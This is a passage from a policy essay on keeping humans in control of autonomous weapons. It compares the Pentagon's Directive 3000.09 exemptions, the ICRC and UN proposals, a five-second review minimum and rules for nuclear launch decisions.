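Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do autonomous weapons that only use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers. The most relevant exemption covers weapons that fire by themselves under an operator's supervision. They may select "materiel" targets to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks when locally defending a base or a crewed ship or vehicle. They may also defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations.

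This exemption covers the Phalanx gun and Emil Michael's example of a laser protecting a base full of sleeping soldiers. His Golden Dome example fits less well, because an interceptor that hits a rocket over Siberia two minutes after launch isn't local defense in any ordinary sense. On a plain reading, it would need senior approval. A machine that finds and destroys a rocket launcher about to fire on a base isn't exempt either, because it attacks the launcher instead of intercepting the rocket.

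The exemption has grown since 2012. The 2012 directive covered the defense of manned bases and onboard defense of manned platforms, and it excluded selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version added networked defense, in which the weapon may be far from the base it protects, and the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exemption applies to uncrewed vehicles even when the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. The best argument for automatic fire, a captain's duty to protect his crew, doesn't apply to a vessel with no one aboard.

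It is unclear how much the review restrains anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had needed to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or program managers had stayed within the exemptions. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized another loophole, which lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply.

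### The 2026 revision and the Pentagon's levels of risk

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and keeps commanders accountable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. A human on the loop meets that definition, so the order doesn't require anyone to approve attacks.

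In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions but keeping their structure. No new directive appears to have been public by the September 3 deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy. A Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

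Michael has only outlined the Pentagon's plan to match autonomy to risk. SecurityWeek quoted two examples from his podcast remarks, the missile and the drones over the base, and both are from the low-risk end. In the published remarks, he doesn't give an example of a high-risk weapon or say who would assign the risk levels.

A change to American targeting doctrine suggests that the line may move. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Humans currently initiate actions, but the new text describes AI initiating them while a human monitors. The text also states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

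This doctrine covers how the military chooses what to attack, including strikes that staffs plan for days. If the change happens, on-the-loop supervision would spread from missile defense to attacks for which a risk-based policy would keep a human in the loop. The document also warns against relying too much on AI and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Those assurances describe present practice and don't address the future, which is the subject of the disputed chapter.

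### The Red Cross line between people and objects

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. Under its proposal, governments would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are nearby. They would also limit the area, duration and number of attacks. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

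A ban on targeting people makes sense because a soldier, unlike a missile, can surrender or fall wounded at any moment. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine replace human decisions about life and death.

Crewed vehicles don't fit neatly into either category. A tank is military by nature, so the ICRC's rules appear to let a machine attack it within the other limits, even though several people may be inside. If each person is owed a human judgment, so is each member of the crew. The ICRC's distinction is easier to defend as a rule about reliability, because a machine can recognize a tank more dependably than it can tell a fighter from a civilian. But the crew of a correctly identified tank may still be trying to surrender.

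### A graded scheme

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a more finely divided scheme in "Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems" (2021). They drew on five levels of control that the roboticist Noel Sharkey had described:

1. A person chooses the target and starts the attack.
2. The machine lists possible targets, and a person picks one.
3. The machine picks a target, and a person has to approve the attack.
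4. The machine picks a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The machine attacks without anyone's involvement.

At every level, people have to be able to catch failures, bear legal responsibility and make the moral decisions. The stricter levels are the default because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. A lower level is permissible only if an international agreement allows that exception.

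Under the American directive, Pentagon officials decide which weapons are exempt. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require other governments to agree. This would make the exceptions harder to widen, but it would also give rivals a say over a country's defenses. Agreement should be easiest for guns like the Phalanx, since about 40 militaries already have autonomous weapons of some kind.

The schemes treat the same weapons quite differently:

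| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ship's gun firing at missiles | No senior review | Allowed within limits | Veto may be enough if states agree |
| Munition that hunts tanks and nobody can recall | Senior review | Not allowed, since nobody can switch it off | Not allowed by default |
| Munition that hunts foot soldiers | Senior review | Banned | Not allowed by default |

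### The UN draft and the votes

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Their negotiating draft is called the "rolling text" because the chairman revises it between meetings. The 2025 versions call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on targets, duration, area and scale. They resemble the ICRC's position but don't include its general ban on targeting people.

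The wording is flexible enough for governments that disagree on a great deal to accept. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" and that NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care." The word "appropriate" lets the human role vary with the weapon, which is the purpose of this compromise. But it also lets each government decide what is appropriate, and a government might decide that a quick look at a list of targets is enough.

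In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. The expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The conference works by consensus, so a single government can block negotiations there.

The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution in favor of completing the draft as a step toward negotiations. Russia and the United States voted against it, though the United States had supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. A majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in 1997. But a treaty does little to regulate war between equal powers if they don't join it.

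### What five seconds buys

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The law would exclude time-critical defensive systems.

The five-second minimum comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation. According to ARI, people can't form even a minimal picture in less than about three seconds, and they gain little after about seven. In one of the two studies it cites, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds and had them mark where the other cars were and how fast they were moving. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed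 estimates were still improving at 20. An air-defense crew also needs to know how a track is moving, as the false report aboard *Vincennes* of a diving aircraft showed. This supports a minimum longer than five seconds, which ARI places at the lower end of what is workable.

ARI's main examples are the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but the proposal's exclusion for time-critical defensive systems would surely cover Patriot in its automatic mode. (ARI says the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British accident summary gives his crew about a minute.) There is a good reason for the exclusion, since a subsonic missile crosses the Phalanx gun's whole range in only about five seconds.

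The five-second minimum would then apply mostly to attacks on targets that aren't yet attacking anyone. It would add little delay to these attacks, since five seconds is 0.4% of a 20-minute kill chain, but it would also achieve little. The reviewers in Gaza reportedly took about 20 seconds per target, four times the proposed minimum. In five seconds, an officer might notice that the "launcher" on his screen is a fire engine, but he can't find out who lives in a building.

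The law would also have to specify how to count the five seconds when a machine proposes several attacks at once. If it proposes 40 and all the five-second periods run simultaneously, a single supervisor has an average of an eighth of a second for each attack. To prevent this, the law could require five seconds of one person's attention for every attack, which comes to 200 seconds for all 40.

ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, so a weapon should keep waiting for approval if its supervisor does nothing. If it instead fires after a pause, he has only a short time to veto the strike, and a mistaken strike goes ahead if he is looking at another screen. A munition that has lost its radio link can't receive approval, so it would have to hold its fire unless it had a waiver. In a peer conflict, jamming could make such waivers routine.

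The waiver procedure may matter more than the five-second minimum. A commander who wanted to remove people from the decision to attack would have to give a reason, and Congress would learn how often this happened. The procedure would be just as useful if the minimum were 30 seconds. Congress could also set different minimums, with none for intercepting incoming missiles and several minutes for attacking a building.

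### Nuclear weapons at the opposite pole

The case for having a human decide is strongest for the use of nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and even the roughly 20 minutes of warning before an intercontinental attack is far more time than a ship's crew has.

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is not legally binding, and it does not define control or provide a way to verify it. It covers the decision to launch, but not the software leaders use to determine whether an attack is under way. A president who has only a few minutes to respond to an attack that the software rates as certain is formally in control, but may have little left to judge.

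American law includes the same principle. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it set no penalties. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, which did not pass, would have gone further by barring federal money for any autonomous launch of a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

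Trump's June 2026 memorandum weakened the written safeguards somewhat. It rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and associated guidance that had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex that might. The statute remains in force, and there is no public sign that the United States plans to automate a launch.

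Fast defense and deliberate attack are not entirely separate, because one incoming missile can require both a quick decision to intercept it and a slow decision about retaliation. If software labels the object a warhead in time to launch an interceptor, the president may see the same label minutes later. The effectiveness of a rule that keeps the president in control therefore depends on whether his staff can check that label with other sensors.

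### When a defensive weapon goes on the attack

Many weapons can be used for both defense and attack. The US Navy's SM-6 missile intercepts aircraft and missiles, and it can also strike ships. The directive therefore exempts particular uses rather than whole weapons. Commanders need senior approval to use a system with an exempt use in any other way, and they can enforce this rule if the system records its settings.

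But a defensive weapon can also accompany an attack. Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed boat into an enemy harbor with a supervised gun that fires automatically at any military vessel that comes within 2 km. The gun is defending a deployed uncrewed vessel, and a patrol boat with eight sailors aboard would probably count as a materiel target, since the Pentagon uses "materiel" for ships, tanks and aircraft whether or not anyone is inside. On a plain reading, the gun would be exempt from the senior review even though the mission is an attack and only the other side has people in danger.

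Limiting the exemption to incoming missiles, shells and drones would close this gap. Defenders could no longer use it to fire automatically at a crewed aircraft about to drop bombs. The loss would probably be modest, because crews already tend to use Patriot's semi-automatic mode against aircraft.

### When the missile has a pilot

A rule that depends on the target works only if the machine has identified the target correctly. In 2003, the Patriot software classified a Tornado jet as a missile, so the rules for missiles applied to the two British airmen aboard. One wrong label can cause a mistaken attack and remove the human review that might have stopped it.

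A military could instead choose which rule applies based on what the crew have excluded. It would allow automatic fire when an object is too fast to be any aircraft known to be nearby, or when the airspace is reliably empty. A person would decide in all other cases.

This would weaken the ship's defense less than it seems, because the missiles that most resemble aircraft are slow and leave more time to respond. In the earlier example, a ship had 61 seconds to respond to a subsonic sea-skimmer and 15 to a supersonic one. A person could spend 20 seconds checking the slow track and still leave time to intercept it. The approach fails if the radar detects the missile late or if dozens arrive together. The captain then has to choose between automatic fire that might hit a friendly aircraft and checks that might let a missile through.

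### Emergencies that widen the exemptions

In a war between equal powers, there would be an urgent military need nearly every day. The waiver of senior review in Directive 3000.09 would therefore be easiest to justify when that review mattered most, and the directive sets no expiration date for a waiver.

Urgency has changed the procedures for counter-drone weapons even before such a war. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of September 28, 2026, in which Hegseth orders commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using these weapons. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. An official who rejects a request must provide a signed explanation, which goes to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memo, as Vincent reported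 in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

The memo's hurry is understandable, because drones have killed American troops and the memo doesn't change the rules on when soldiers may fire. But it requires officials who want to wait to justify the delay, whereas ARI's proposal would require commanders to justify removing the human from the decision.

Supporters of broad waivers can reply that in the first large raid, commanders would break any rule that allowed no exceptions. If 400 drones attack a base whose operators can handle only 40, its commander will switch to automatic fire whatever the rule is. A waiver at least leaves a record. It would restrain him more if it named the weapon, the area and the reason, and expired after two weeks unless someone outside his command renewed it. A two-year war would require about 52 renewals. Officials might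 start signing them unread, but each renewal would also give them a chance to compare mistaken attacks with lives saved.

### Rules that a rival can't inspect

A government can count an enemy's missile launchers from space, but it can't see whether their software waits for human approval. Even if inspectors found a five-second delay in the code, an update could remove it overnight. Critics therefore expect honest states to slow themselves down while others cheat.

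This problem is serious for only some weapons. If both sides let their ships fire automatically at incoming missiles, neither has much reason to object, so there is nothing to verify. With nuclear weapons, a government that fears an accidental launch has its own reason to keep a person in control, even if it doubts its rival. Cheating gives the greatest advantage in fast strikes on launchers, radars and command posts, where seconds can determine which side fires first.

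Governments could make partial checks on those strikes by observing each other's exercises or keeping tamper-resistant records that show after an incident whether a person approved the attack. Such records might help prove that a strike was a malfunction, but sharing them could reveal how the weapon works, and they would arrive too late to stop the first exchange.

A country may also have reasons to keep a rule that its rival breaks. Human approval can prevent the country's forces from attacking civilians or their own aircraft, whatever the enemy does. The requirements in Directive 3000.09 don't depend on Chinese or Russian restraint. But a government that expected to lose enough by being slower would drop human approval, as in the game between two equal states.
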